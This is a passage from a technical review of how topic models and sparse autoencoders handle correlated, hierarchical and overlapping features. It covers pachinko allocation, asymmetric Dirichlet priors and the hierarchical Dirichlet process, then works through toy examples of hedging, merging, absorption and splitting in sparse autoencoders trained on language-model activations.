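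Li and McCallum fitted the models on three-quarters of a set of 1,647 conference abstracts and evaluated them on the rest. Pachinko allocation reached its highest likelihood with 160 topics, slightly above the correlated topic model's highest. With few topics, the correlated topic model did better than both pachinko allocation and LDA. The correlated topic model did noticeably worse than the others with little training data, which Li and McCallum attribute to its many parameters.

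Pachinko allocation also changed the topics themselves. One of its topics had the leading words "signals", "source", "separation", "eeg", "sources" and "blind", which clearly describes blind source separation. The closest LDA topic had "signal", "signals", "single", "time", "low" and "source". Human judges preferred the pachinko topic in 19 of 25 such pairs. But Li and McCallum kept only pairs that shared at least five of their top 20 words, so the comparison left out topics that only one model had found. It therefore supports the view that super-topics sharpen existing topics, but doesn't show whether the many additional topics are any good.

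Super-topics make the right structure harder to determine than with LDA, as Li, Blei and McCallum (2012) acknowledge in *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation*. A super-topic also has no words of its own, only topics. If several narrow genetics topics share words such as "gene" and "dna", the model has to repeat these words in each topic or put them in a separate topic. *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation* extends the model so that general topics can hold words that several specific topics share.

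### Asking for too many topics

Priors that allow correlation don't directly address splitting. Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009), in *Rethinking LDA*, found that a much smaller change reduces it. LDA users commonly set all the α values equal, which makes every topic equally common in advance. Wallach and colleagues write αᵢ as αmᵢ, where the mᵢ add up to one, and estimate the mᵢ from the data. If the other words of a document include nᵢ words from topic i and N words in total, the probability that a further word comes from topic i, before we look at the word itself, is

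(nᵢ + αmᵢ) / (N + α)

Suppose a model has two topics with the same word probabilities because the researcher asked for more topics than the data needed. With equal α values, a document that contains neither topic so far is equally likely to use either, so different documents use different copies and the source is split between them. If the α values are estimated instead, the more common copy gets a larger mᵢ, which makes it more likely in other documents too, and the spare copy stays rare.

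Wallach and colleagues tested this on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics. They tracked which topics the words from the largest topic in the 25-topic model were assigned to as the number of topics grew. With the asymmetric prior, 80% of those words were in seven topics when the model had 100. With the symmetric prior, they were spread over many more. The researchers conclude that new topics "nibble away" at existing ones instead of splitting them evenly, and that using too many topics is less risky than using too few.

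The 80% figure may exaggerate the benefit for meaningful topics. The abstracts still contained common function words, and in the 50-topic model with the asymmetric prior, the most-used topic consisted of words like "the", "a", "of" and "to". The largest topic in the 25-topic model was probably similar, so the figure may mostly describe function words. A second measurement compares how two models divide all the words in the collection into topics. By this measure, the asymmetric model changed less between 25 and 100 topics than the symmetric one did between 25 and 50. This is better evidence that the prior limits splitting in general.

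The asymmetric prior also clearly changed how function words were spread across topics. With the symmetric prior, function words were among the leading words of all the topics that Wallach and colleagues list. These words are common in every document, but a prior that makes all topics equally common makes it hard for one topic to be large in every document, so the function words were mixed into the other topics. The torso in the swimmer drawings contaminated the limbs in a similar way. The asymmetric prior allows one topic to be very common, and that topic collected most of the function words, which left the others cleaner.

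An asymmetric Dirichlet is still a Dirichlet, so the correlations between topics' shares remain negative and depend only on the average shares. Some of the splitting in topic models therefore came from assuming that all topics are equally common, and could be reduced without modelling which topics occur together. Optimising the mᵢ for 25 topics took under 30 minutes, compared with over four hours for a fully Bayesian treatment, and the predictions were about equally good.

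### Inferring the number of topics

*Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Teh, Jordan and colleagues, 2005) replaces the fixed number of topics with an unlimited list. All documents share a common set of topic weights, which come from dividing a stick of length 1. The first topic gets a random fraction of the stick, the second a random fraction of what is left, and so on. If the fractions average 0.2, the first three topics get average weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128. Each document has its own topic shares, which vary around the common weights.

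During Gibbs sampling, the model compares the existing topics with the option of opening a new one. For an existing topic k, the weight is

(nₖ + α₀βₖ) × (probability of the word in topic k)

where nₖ counts the document's other words from topic k, βₖ is the topic's common weight, and α₀ controls how closely documents follow the common weights. The same expression for a new topic has no word count, and uses the part of the stick that no current topic has claimed. Topics that lose all their words disappear. The number of topics can therefore rise or fall as the data require.

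The first factor has the same form as the numerator in Wallach and colleagues' formula, with α₀βₖ in place of αmᵢ. The forms match because the two models are closely related. Teh and colleagues show that their process is the limit of a finite topic model as the number of topics grows, and that finite model has the same prior on shares as the fully Bayesian version of the asymmetric prior. In practice, one can choose a generous number of topics and let the unneeded ones stay small, or let the sampler add and remove topics, which takes more computation.

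On 5,838 abstracts about nematode biology, the hierarchical Dirichlet process predicted held-out abstracts as well as the best of a series of LDA models with 10 to 120 topics. It also inferred a number of topics in the range where LDA did best, so researchers don't need to search for a good number. But the experiment doesn't show that the number of topics that best predicts words matches the number of subjects in the abstracts.

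Given the topic weights shared by all documents, a document's topic proportions in the hierarchical Dirichlet process follow a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA, so this model doesn't represent positive correlations between topics either. In Li and McCallum's comparison, it did about as well as the best LDA model and worse than the best pachinko allocation model, so choosing the number of topics automatically did not make up for ignoring which topics occur together.

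## Is a sparse autoencoder a topic model, a form of ICA, or neither?

We can interpret an SAE's loss probabilistically. If the noise is Gaussian, the reconstruction error is, up to constants, the negative log-probability of the activations given the latents. The L1 penalty is then the negative log of a prior over the latents, and minimising the sum gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable latents given the activations. Both a topic model and ICA can supply such a prior, but each requires conditions that real SAEs don't fully meet.

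### A topic model for embeddings

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, adapt LDA to embeddings, where each "document" is a list of numbers instead of a list of words. Their continuous topic model generates an embedding x as follows:

1. Draw the topic shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ. Contributions play the role of words.
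3. For each contribution, draw a topic k according to the shares, a direction near the topic's mean direction μₖ, and a strength from a gamma distribution with shape α₀ and rate β.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add Gaussian noise with variance σ².

They then make three assumptions. First, the contributions are very numerous and very small, so ρ grows without limit and α₀ shrinks to zero while their product approaches a constant κ. The total strength of topic k then follows a gamma distribution with shape κθₖ. Second, all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction. Third, the total strengths of different topics are mutually independent given the document's shares.

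If κ is large, the topics' actual proportions of the total strength S are close to θ. The embedding is then x = Wz + ε, where the columns of W are the topic directions and z = Sθ. The negative log-posterior is, up to a constant,

‖x − Wz‖² / 2σ² + βS + (1 − κ) log S + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

The αₖ are the Dirichlet parameters. Setting κ and every αₖ to 1 removes both logarithms. S is the sum of the latents, so βS is an L1 penalty. The result is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β.

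This derivation needs a large κ in one step and κ = 1 in the next, which conflict. With κ = 100, a topic with a share of 0.5 makes up 50% of the total strength on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With κ = 1, the standard deviation is 35 points, so θ describes the actual proportions poorly.

We can avoid the conflict by giving all K topics equal shares in every document and setting κ = K. The topic strengths are then independent exponential variables, and the L1 loss follows directly. But documents no longer have their own topic mixtures, so the model retains little of LDA. It is a noisy mixture of independent, non-negative sources, which is much closer to ICA.

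For TopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata use a prior that allows a topic's strength to be exactly zero. Finding the most probable set of active topics would require searching all possible sets, so they treat the TopK encoder as an approximation that picks a set of fixed size.

### Where correlated topics would enter

Under the third assumption, if a document has a genetics share of 0.5 and a disease share of 0.3, an unusually strong genetics contribution in that document gives no information about the strength of disease. The two strengths can still rise and fall together across documents, because the shares themselves may be correlated. The Poisson distribution already guarantees the third assumption, since dividing a Poisson number of contributions among topics gives independent counts.

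Girrbach and Akata write that this assumption restricts their derivation to SAEs with independent features. The uniform Dirichlet prior on the shares seems to be a more important restriction, because it can't represent genetics as more closely related to disease than to astronomy.

The resulting latents aren't independent either. They share the total strength S, which gives any two of them a correlation of (K − 1)/(3K − 1), or about one third in a large dictionary. Independent exponential latents nevertheless give the same MAP loss, because the negative log of a product of terms exp(−βzₖ) is βΣₖzₖ. The losses match even though the priors differ because the location of a density's peak depends on the coordinates, and the first derivation maximises the density over S and θ while the second maximises it over z. The L1 loss is therefore compatible with a factorised prior (a product of separate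 priors for each latent), but it doesn't imply one.

Girrbach and Akata don't try a correlated prior, but their formula suggests where it would go. The logistic-normal prior of the correlated topic model would replace the final term with

½(η − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(η − m) + Σₖ log θₖ

where ηₖ = log(zₖ/z_K) for the first K − 1 topics, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance of η. The off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ would link the latents for genetics and disease. But this prior gives zero density to any code in which a latent is exactly zero, and nearly all of an SAE's latents are zero on any one input. A usable version would need a separate mechanism for deciding which latents are active.

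### Does the derivation show that latents can't steer?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, rather than mechanisms for steering the network. Researchers steer a network by adding a latent's direction to the activations during a computation, then check whether the output changes as intended.

The conclusion about steering doesn't follow from the derivation, because a model of how activations are distributed doesn't describe what later layers do with them. Two networks could be identical up to the layer where we record activations, but differ afterward in whether they use the genetics direction. The same SAE and the same topic model would describe both networks' activations equally well, but steering with genetics could work only in the network that uses that direction.

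Girrbach and Akata cite relevant reports of failed steering by other researchers, but don't test steering themselves. Their experiments use text and image embeddings to test whether SAEs produce good topics. They train an SAE with 3,072 latents on each of five text collections, learn a distribution over words for each latent, and cluster the latents into 50 to 500 topics. A language model then tries to pick out the intruder among six words, five of which come from the same topic. With 50 topics, it succeeds 54% of the time on the SAE topics and 45% on topics from the best of eight other topic models, while guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. With 500 topics, it succeeds 40% of the time on the SAE topics and 32% on those from the best other model.

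These results show that SAE latents are a good basis for building topics. The results are weaker evidence that individual latents match real themes, because the clustering groups latents with similar words. It can therefore recombine latents that the SAE split from a single theme, and it favours coherent word lists.

### When sparse coding is ICA

The connection to ICA is older and more exact. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, starts from the sparse coding loss, which is a squared reconstruction error plus a separate penalty for each source. He interprets the penalties as a factorised prior. The best dictionary A is then the one that makes the data most probable:

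p(x | A) = ∫ p(x | A, s) p(s) ds

The integral covers every possible code s, weighted by how well it reproduces x. If there are as many sources as measurements, no noise, and an invertible A, only one code reproduces x exactly, namely s = Wx with W = A⁻¹. The integral then reduces to a single term:

log p(x | A) = Σᵢ log pᵢ(wᵢᵀx) + log |det W|

This is the ICA likelihood, and maximising it gives the learning rule that Bell and Sejnowski had published in 1995. The reconstruction error disappears because every invertible dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly. The determinant prevents the algorithm from making the outputs more probable just by shrinking them towards zero.

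If the data are white and W is a rotation, the determinant is constant, so an L1 penalty selects the rotation whose outputs have the smallest average absolute value. FastICA solves nearly the same problem for sparse sources when it uses log cosh, a smoothed absolute value.

### What changes with more latents than dimensions?

SAEs usually have many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so infinitely many codes reproduce the same activation and the integral over codes no longer reduces to one term. Olshausen approximates the integral by the largest value of its integrand, using only the best code for each sample. This gives back the sparse coding loss, but without the determinant. Training must therefore fix the lengths of the dictionary columns. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling a column and halving the corresponding latent.

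The sources also become dependent once we observe the data. Suppose two independent sources produce one measurement, x = s₁ + s₂. If we observe x = 1, then s₂ = 1 − s₁, so each source determines the other. *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations* (Teh, Welling and colleagues, 2003) explains that this effect, called explaining away, makes inference hard in overcomplete models with independent sources. The best value for one source depends on the values of the others, so we have to solve for them jointly.

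Overcomplete ICA can avoid this by keeping a linear filter for each output. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) describes the forward transform of overcomplete ICA as explicit and linear, and that of sparse coding as implicit and nonlinear. An SAE falls between the two because it decodes like sparse coding but computes each latent with a linear filter and a threshold. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such encoders cannot recover sparse codes optimally, and report that more expressive encoders do better. They suggest that this weakness may help explain why SAEs trained on different networks don't always find the same features.

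Linear filters create another problem, because without a determinant two of them can learn the same direction. *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* replaces ICA's requirement that filters be perpendicular with a penalty on reconstruction error, which also makes the method formally similar to a sparse autoencoder. But *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2016) proves that this penalty doesn't prevent duplicates.

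For white data, the error depends on the squared cosines of the angles between filters. Suppose four directions in a plane form two perpendicular pairs. The squared cosines add up to 2 however we rotate one pair relative to the other, so the error is the same even when the pairs coincide and the dictionary contains two copies of each direction. Livezey and colleagues therefore propose a cost that uses fourth powers, which add up to 2 for the duplicated dictionary but only 1 when the pairs are 45° apart. Sparse coding already discourages duplicates, because once one copy has accounted for a source, the other is not needed.

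The two methods therefore needn't find the same directions in a network. Liu and Han compared ICA components with the decoder directions of public SAEs for the same layers of language models. Many components had a fairly similar SAE direction, but the two sets didn't match one-to-one.

### A wrong prior can still give the right features

SAEs can recover dependent features, even though their loss can be derived from a factorised prior, which treats features as independent. The prior only makes some codes more probable than others, and the data can outweigh it. Whitening in ICA, by contrast, forces the outputs to be uncorrelated whatever the data are like.

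In the example of the 100 articles on genetics and disease, suppose the two subjects have perpendicular directions of unit length, and we want the two-column dictionary that reconstructs the articles exactly with the smallest L1 penalty. The true directions have a penalty of 60. If latents can be negative, "genetics plus disease" and "genetics minus disease" have a lower penalty of 56.6. This second pair would have a penalty of 72.1 if the subjects were independent, so the correlation leads sparse coding to the wrong answer here.

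However, an SAE's latents can't be negative, and the wrong pair of directions would require a latent of −0.71 for each article that is only about disease. The true directions have the lowest penalty among non-negative codes. Minimizing the loss therefore recovers two features with a correlation of 0.52, even though the loss function is the same as for independent features. This holds for a dictionary with exactly two latents, but SAEs with too few or too many can behave differently.

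### Recovery from sparsity alone

Klindt and colleagues argue more generally that training leads a network to represent the sources linearly, sparse coding then separates them, and interpretability scores measure how well this worked. The sparse coding step relies on compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of n sources are active, the number of dimensions has to exceed roughly k log(n/k) times an unknown constant. If the constant were 1, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for a million features with about 500 active at once.

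The third step is less reliable when features are correlated. It depends on true features being more interpretable than mixtures of them, but a latent that merges genetics and disease could look like a sensible latent for medical genetics.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt replace the first step with a theorem that also covers superposition. They consider a network trained to classify inputs. The log-probabilities of the labels depend linearly on the sources s, but only through a projection A\*s that has fewer dimensions than there are sources. The network has at least as many dimensions as the projection. If training reaches the global optimum, the part of the activations that the classifier uses equals As for some matrix A that discards exactly the same information as A\*.

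The theorem then requires that at most k sources are active at once and that A\* satisfies the spark condition, as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem. Since A discards the same information as A\*, only one code with at most k active sources fits the activations. Neither condition restricts how often sources occur together, so the theorem allows any distribution over sparse codes, even one in which genetics and disease are active together on every input.

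Although the L1 penalty corresponds to independent sources, minimising the L1 norm can recover strongly dependent ones exactly. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose only the third source is active, with a value of 1. The first two could reproduce the same activation with values 0.6 and 0.8, but the L1 norm would be 1.4 instead of 1, so minimising it gives the right answer. If the first two sources are in fact active with those values, the same method wrongly picks the third. It succeeds for every code with at most k active sources if A, the matrix of directions, satisfies the null space property: for any nonzero vector that A maps to zero, the absolute values of any k entries add up to less than those of the rest. Here the vector is (0.6, 0.8, −1), up to scaling, which meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. The property depends only on the directions,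 so it can hold however dependent the sources are.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies when the task depends on only a few combinations of the sources, whereas superposition usually involves many features that matter separately. Zhou and Klindt prove that the optimal representation is generally nonlinear when the network has too few dimensions for its task, but they assume that the sources can take every combination of values within some region, which rules out exactly sparse sources. Neither theorem covers sparse features that all matter separately to a network with too few dimensions.

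The theorem also shows how to recover the code once we know A, whereas an SAE has to learn A from the activations. Some methods for learning A also have guarantees, including the one in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013). Hillar and Sommer, and Garfinkle and Hillar, showed that learning A doesn't require independent sources either, but the data must include enough different sets of active sources. If we already knew A, we could recover gene therapy even if it never appeared without genetics.

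Learning the dictionary was also the hard part in Zhou and Klindt's simulations, which had 16 sources and eight dimensions. When the dictionary A was known, L1 recovery was nearly perfect for one, two or three active sources. When the algorithm also had to learn A, the average correlation between true and recovered sources was only about 0.86 with one active source, and it fell further with more. One active source should be the easiest case, since every sample then lies along one of 16 lines.

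These simulations drew the active sources uniformly at random, so they don't test dependent features. A separate test of dependence used five sources and five neurons, a setting where another theorem predicts that each neuron will represent one source. That theorem assumes that the sources are independent within each class, but giving them a correlation of 0.5 within classes lowered the average match between neurons and sources only from 0.994 to 0.968.

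## How do sparse autoencoders merge and split correlated features?

Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with one latent per feature can recover both positively and negatively correlated features, even with a very weak L1 penalty. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at once, so SAEs trained on language models rarely have the right width or sparsity. The resulting errors depend on which is wrong, and on whether the features are merely correlated or form a hierarchy.

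### One latent for two features

Suppose 40 of 100 articles are about genetics, and ten of those are also about gene therapy. The other 60 are about neither. The two subjects have perpendicular directions g and t of unit length, and we have only one latent, with a unit direction l that serves as both encoder and decoder. Without biases, the reconstruction of x is (l·x)l, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (l·x)². On average, this equals

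E‖x‖² − lᵀMl, with M = E[xxᵀ]

In the coordinates g and t, the second-moment matrix M has rows (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The best latent direction l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and it contains 0.30 of t for each unit of g. Its total error over the 100 articles is 7.0, compared with 10 for the pure genetics direction g. If 30 of the 40 genetics articles covered gene therapy, the best latent would contain 0.85 of t for each unit of g.

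This is hedging, and the reconstruction error alone produces it. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these two sets of frequencies and found that an L1 penalty did not move the minimum. By the formula above, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 raises the share of t only from 0.303 to 0.306. Gene therapy never appears without genetics, so tilting the latent towards it doesn't make the latent fire on more articles.

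Real SAEs have a decoder bias, which can account for the average activation, so the covariance matrix replaces M. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs with biases on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was on for 25% of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 was on. The last column gives the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is the best direction when the L1 penalty is negligible.

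| Relation | Feature 2 on, when feature 1 is on | Feature 2 on, when feature 1 is off | Share of feature 2 per unit of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.23 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.37 |

The trained latents mixed in feature 2 with the predicted sign each time, and in the hierarchical case its share was about a quarter, as expected. With independent features, the latent matched feature 1, and the bias included 0.2 of feature 2, which is that feature's average value.

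The L1 penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 is on alone, and a coefficient of 0.1 penalized this extra firing enough to prevent the mixing. A negative amount of feature 2 never causes extra firing, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

In a language model, we can't compare latents with the true features, so Chanin and colleagues check how an SAE's old latents change when they add new ones. If an old latent was hedging, it should lose its share of a feature once that feature has its own latent.

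The hedging degree compares two SAEs that start as copies of one SAE trained on 250 million tokens. One copy gains 64 new latents and trains on another 250 million tokens, while the other continues training without them. For each old latent, the metric takes the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs and measures how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents. It then subtracts the same measurement for 64 random directions and averages the results over all old latents. The metric uses the decoder because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

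On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model from Google, the hedging degree was by far the highest for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but no SAE reached zero. A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

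The decline with width is convincing evidence of hedging. The small positive values at large widths are weaker evidence, because random directions may be too easy a baseline. Latents probably drift mostly along directions of high activation variance, where the new latents also lie, so some of the overlap could be ordinary drift.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can also merge features when it has enough latents but is allowed to use too few at once. In the earlier collection of 100 articles, 20 covered both genetics and disease, ten only genetics and ten only disease. Suppose the SAE has a latent for each subject, but only one can fire per article. With the true directions, each joint article loses one subject, for a total squared error of 20. If we leave the disease latent unchanged but tilt the genetics latent until it contains 0.78 units of disease per unit of genetics, and also use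 the tilted latent for the joint articles, the error falls to 4.4.

*Sparse but Wrong* proves that this pressure exists for any number of perpendicular features. Suppose features i and j have strengths mᵢ and mⱼ on an input where latent i fires but the limit excludes latent j. Adding a small share ε of feature j to latent i changes the squared error from mⱼ² to

(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²)

which falls at a rate of 2mᵢmⱼ as ε rises from zero. On every other input, the error changes only in proportion to ε². The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training moves away from it.

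The proof leaves out biases and doesn't require correlation, only that more features are sometimes active than the limit allows. The trained SAEs in the five-feature experiment had biases, and they showed no mixing at zero correlation. They also mixed in negative amounts of negatively correlated features, whereas the tilt in the proof is always positive. The biases probably explain both differences, since they made covariance the relevant quantity in the one-latent case.

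A larger experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, while with an L0 of 18, some did but many were still correct. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would favor the incorrect dictionary over the correct one.

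Errors from a low L0 can persist after L0 is raised. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, while lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, it fell to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once, and the latents still hedged.

*Sparse but Wrong* puts the best L0 for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at around 200, whereas most public SAEs in its survey have an L0 below 100. Small sets of latents predicted known properties of text best at an L0 of around 200, and the average absolute cosine between decoder directions rose sharply at much lower L0. The cosine is the less reliable of these two measures. Prieto and colleagues found that small trained networks store correlated features along overlapping directions, so the correct dictionary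 for such a network wouldn't have the smallest cosines. The cosine curves also have broad minima, so they are better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one.

Chanin and colleagues found that L0 had only a minor effect on the hedging degree compared with width. This is consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*, because the hedging degree detects only the mixing that goes away when the SAE has more latents. Extra latents don't help much if too few can be active on each input.

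A sparsity penalty can cause merging for a similar reason. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider related features, such as kinds of fruit, whose directions are a shared direction v plus α times a perpendicular direction of their own. If k of them are active, representing each one costs λk when every active latent costs λ. Using only a latent for v costs λ plus a squared error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

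λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active features and 0.375 for three. This calculation compares only two possible codes. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on such data, the switch occurred within one latent of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 settings.

They call this outcome absorption, but it is merging in the sense used here. They also argue that hedging can't explain their results on a real language model because the latents' encoder and decoder directions nearly agree, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging, as Chanin and colleagues define it, affects the encoder and decoder equally, so this agreement isn't evidence against hedging.

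### Absorption and splitting

Researchers noticed splitting before merging. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in a small SAE became separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text in a larger one. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Dorrell notes that one might take this example as evidence that networks don't represent hierarchies. Splitting can leave no latent for the broad concept. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation.

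Chanin and other colleagues described absorption in 2024, after studying how Gemma-2-2b represents the first letters of words. Shi and colleagues report that one latent identified words beginning with S quite well but didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the network's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the units of a network's raw output scores), while zeroing any other latent changed it by no more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, so the dictionary still contained the first-letter information, but in the latent for "short" instead of the general one.

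The genetics articles show why this lowers the loss. This time we have two latents, so the true directions reconstruct all 40 articles perfectly, with a total L1 penalty of 50. Now let the genetics latent's encoder subtract δ times gene therapy, and let the gene therapy latent's decoder include δ times genetics. On a gene therapy article, the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g + (t + δg) = g + t

so it is still perfect for any δ between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues show that the penalty falls steadily as δ grows. At δ = 1, the genetics latent no longer fires on gene therapy articles. The penalty is then 40, or 44.1 if we require decoder columns of unit length.

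Shi and colleagues caution that this compares only one family of solutions, but in this small example we can bound the total L1 norm for every solution with perfect reconstruction. When the columns have unit length, the triangle inequality implies that the L1 norm of a code is at least the length of the vector it reproduces. The 30 articles on genetics alone each have length 1 and the ten gene therapy articles each have length √2, so the total is at least 44.1. Absorption reaches this minimum, so no solution with perfect reconstruction has a lower total.

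In the first-letter experiments, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and increased with both width and sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only one spelling task, so it is hard to know how common absorption is among other features.

An SAE can split a feature even when no finer features exist. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with two round Gaussian clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The data have only two features, one for each cloud, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents helped to reconstruct the random spread within each cloud. An SAE can also divide a feature that occupies a plane, such as the circle of weekdays, among many latents. So more specific latents in a wider SAE don't by themselves show that the network has more specific features.

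### What must hold when a latent is off?

Dorrell asks which dictionaries can be local minima of the usual SAE loss, reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, without assuming anything about how the data arose. He requires non-negative latents and unit-length decoder columns. But he optimizes the latents separately for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute them with an encoder.

For two latents, his main condition is simple. Let θ be the angle between their decoder directions. Over all the inputs where latent 1 is off, we must have

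min(z₂/z̄₂) ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max(z₂/z̄₂)

where z̄₂ is the average of z₂ over all inputs. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged. For larger dictionaries, the condition involves the joint values of all the other latents while one is off.

To see where the upper limit comes from, suppose we subtract a little of latent 2 from latent 1. The result is negative wherever latent 1 was off and latent 2 was on, so we have to raise latent 1 on every input to keep it non-negative, which increases the L1 penalty. If latent 2 is sometimes large while latent 1 is off, this increase outweighs any benefit from the subtraction. If latent 2 is never on while latent 1 is off, we don't have to raise latent 1 at all. The lower limit similarly blocks adding latent 2 to latent 1, and it always holds if the two are sometimes off together.

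Genetics and disease pass this test. When genetics is off, disease is sometimes on, with a value of 1, and its average is 0.3. The ratio therefore ranges from 0 to 3.3, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. How often each combination occurs doesn't affect this range. If 29 articles covered both subjects, one covered only genetics and one covered only disease, the correlation would be 0.95, but the ratio would still range from 0 to 3.3. Bounded component analysis tolerates correlation for much the same reason.

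Genetics and gene therapy fail the condition even though their correlation is only 0.41. Gene therapy is never on when genetics is off, so the ratio is always zero and the condition requires cos θ = 1, meaning that the two latents have the same direction. Otherwise, a small change will lower the loss.

Both splitting and absorption can produce stable latents. Splitting replaces a general latent with latents for mutually exclusive subtypes. These are stable if their directions are perpendicular and they are sometimes all off at once. If they are all off at least half the time, they are stable whatever the angles between their directions. Dorrell describes absorption as the same solution with a leftover category, such as "genetics other than gene therapy".

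He tested the two-latent condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents that fired often enough, he found no violations in 14 million pairs on the kind of web text used for training. He did find violations on code and on French and German Wikipedia, mostly because one latent fired only when another did. When he applied the same SAE to activations from layer 4, he found 146 violating pairs.

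These results support the claim that training removes strict hierarchies between latents. But a single token where the specific latent fires without the general one can be enough to pass the test, so passing it doesn't show that the latents match the network's features.

### What happens as the dictionary grows?

Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that have no latent. The dictionary can leave out a feature if the feature varies enough while each latent is off. But if the dictionary has a latent for dogs and none for labradors, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This agrees with the hierarchical case of hedging.

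If we write the L1 penalty as 2λ‖z‖₁, a new latent can reduce the loss whenever the reconstruction error on some input is longer than λ. In the genetics and disease example, the penalty shrinks each active latent by about λ, so the error on an article about both topics has length √2 λ. Since this exceeds λ, adding a third latent for "genetics and disease together" would reduce the loss. The two original latents are therefore stable only if the SAE has no spare latents.

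With enough latents, splitting continues until every input activates at most one. If two latents reproduce an input exactly, a single latent pointing straight at the input does so with a smaller L1 norm. Inputs that lie on the same ray from the decoder bias can share a latent, and inputs within about λ of the bias need none. For most data, this would take far more latents than any practical SAE has, so the argument describes which solution minimises the loss in the limit and doesn't predict what real dictionaries look like. It does imply that splitting has no natural width at which to stop.

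An SAE can also need two latents to represent a single feature, even when there are no other features. If the feature is active more than half the time, the best bias lies in the middle of its range. One latent then represents values above the bias, and another, pointing the opposite way, represents values below it. Dorrell connects this to pairs of opposite latents that other researchers found in SAEs for Gemma 2. These latents fired on 10% to 50% of inputs.

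### Do trained SAEs reach these solutions?

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Depending on the setting, between none and half of the features were nested, meaning they could fire only when a partner did. With no nesting, about eight features were active at once. Across 200 training runs with a standard L1 penalty, no SAE recovered all the features, and no latent met the criterion for merging two features.

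The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but they activated about 12 to 28 times as many latents as the true code required. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, whereas 256 random directions would give roughly 0.35. Doubling the training time at the best setting barely changed the result, and 3,300 further runs with the usual minibatch training also produced no recoveries or mergers.

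Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach the minima that theory describes. The warning is fair, but his experiment gives little evidence about whether hierarchy causes errors, because the SAEs did just as badly when no features were nested. He also counted a latent as a merger only if it lay very close to a combination of exactly two features, which excluded latents that mixed small amounts of many features. Superposition, the encoder and the L1 penalty probably contributed more to the failure than dependence between features did.

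### Which condition causes which error?

The toy models and the theory together suggest the following pattern for features that are easy enough to learn:

| | Correlated features | Hierarchical features |
|---|---|---|
| Too few latents | Merging, though a strong L1 penalty can prevent it if the correlation is positive and weak | Merging, whatever the L1 penalty |
| Enough latents, but L0 too low | Merging | Merging |
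| One latent per feature, correct L0 | Recovery | Absorption |
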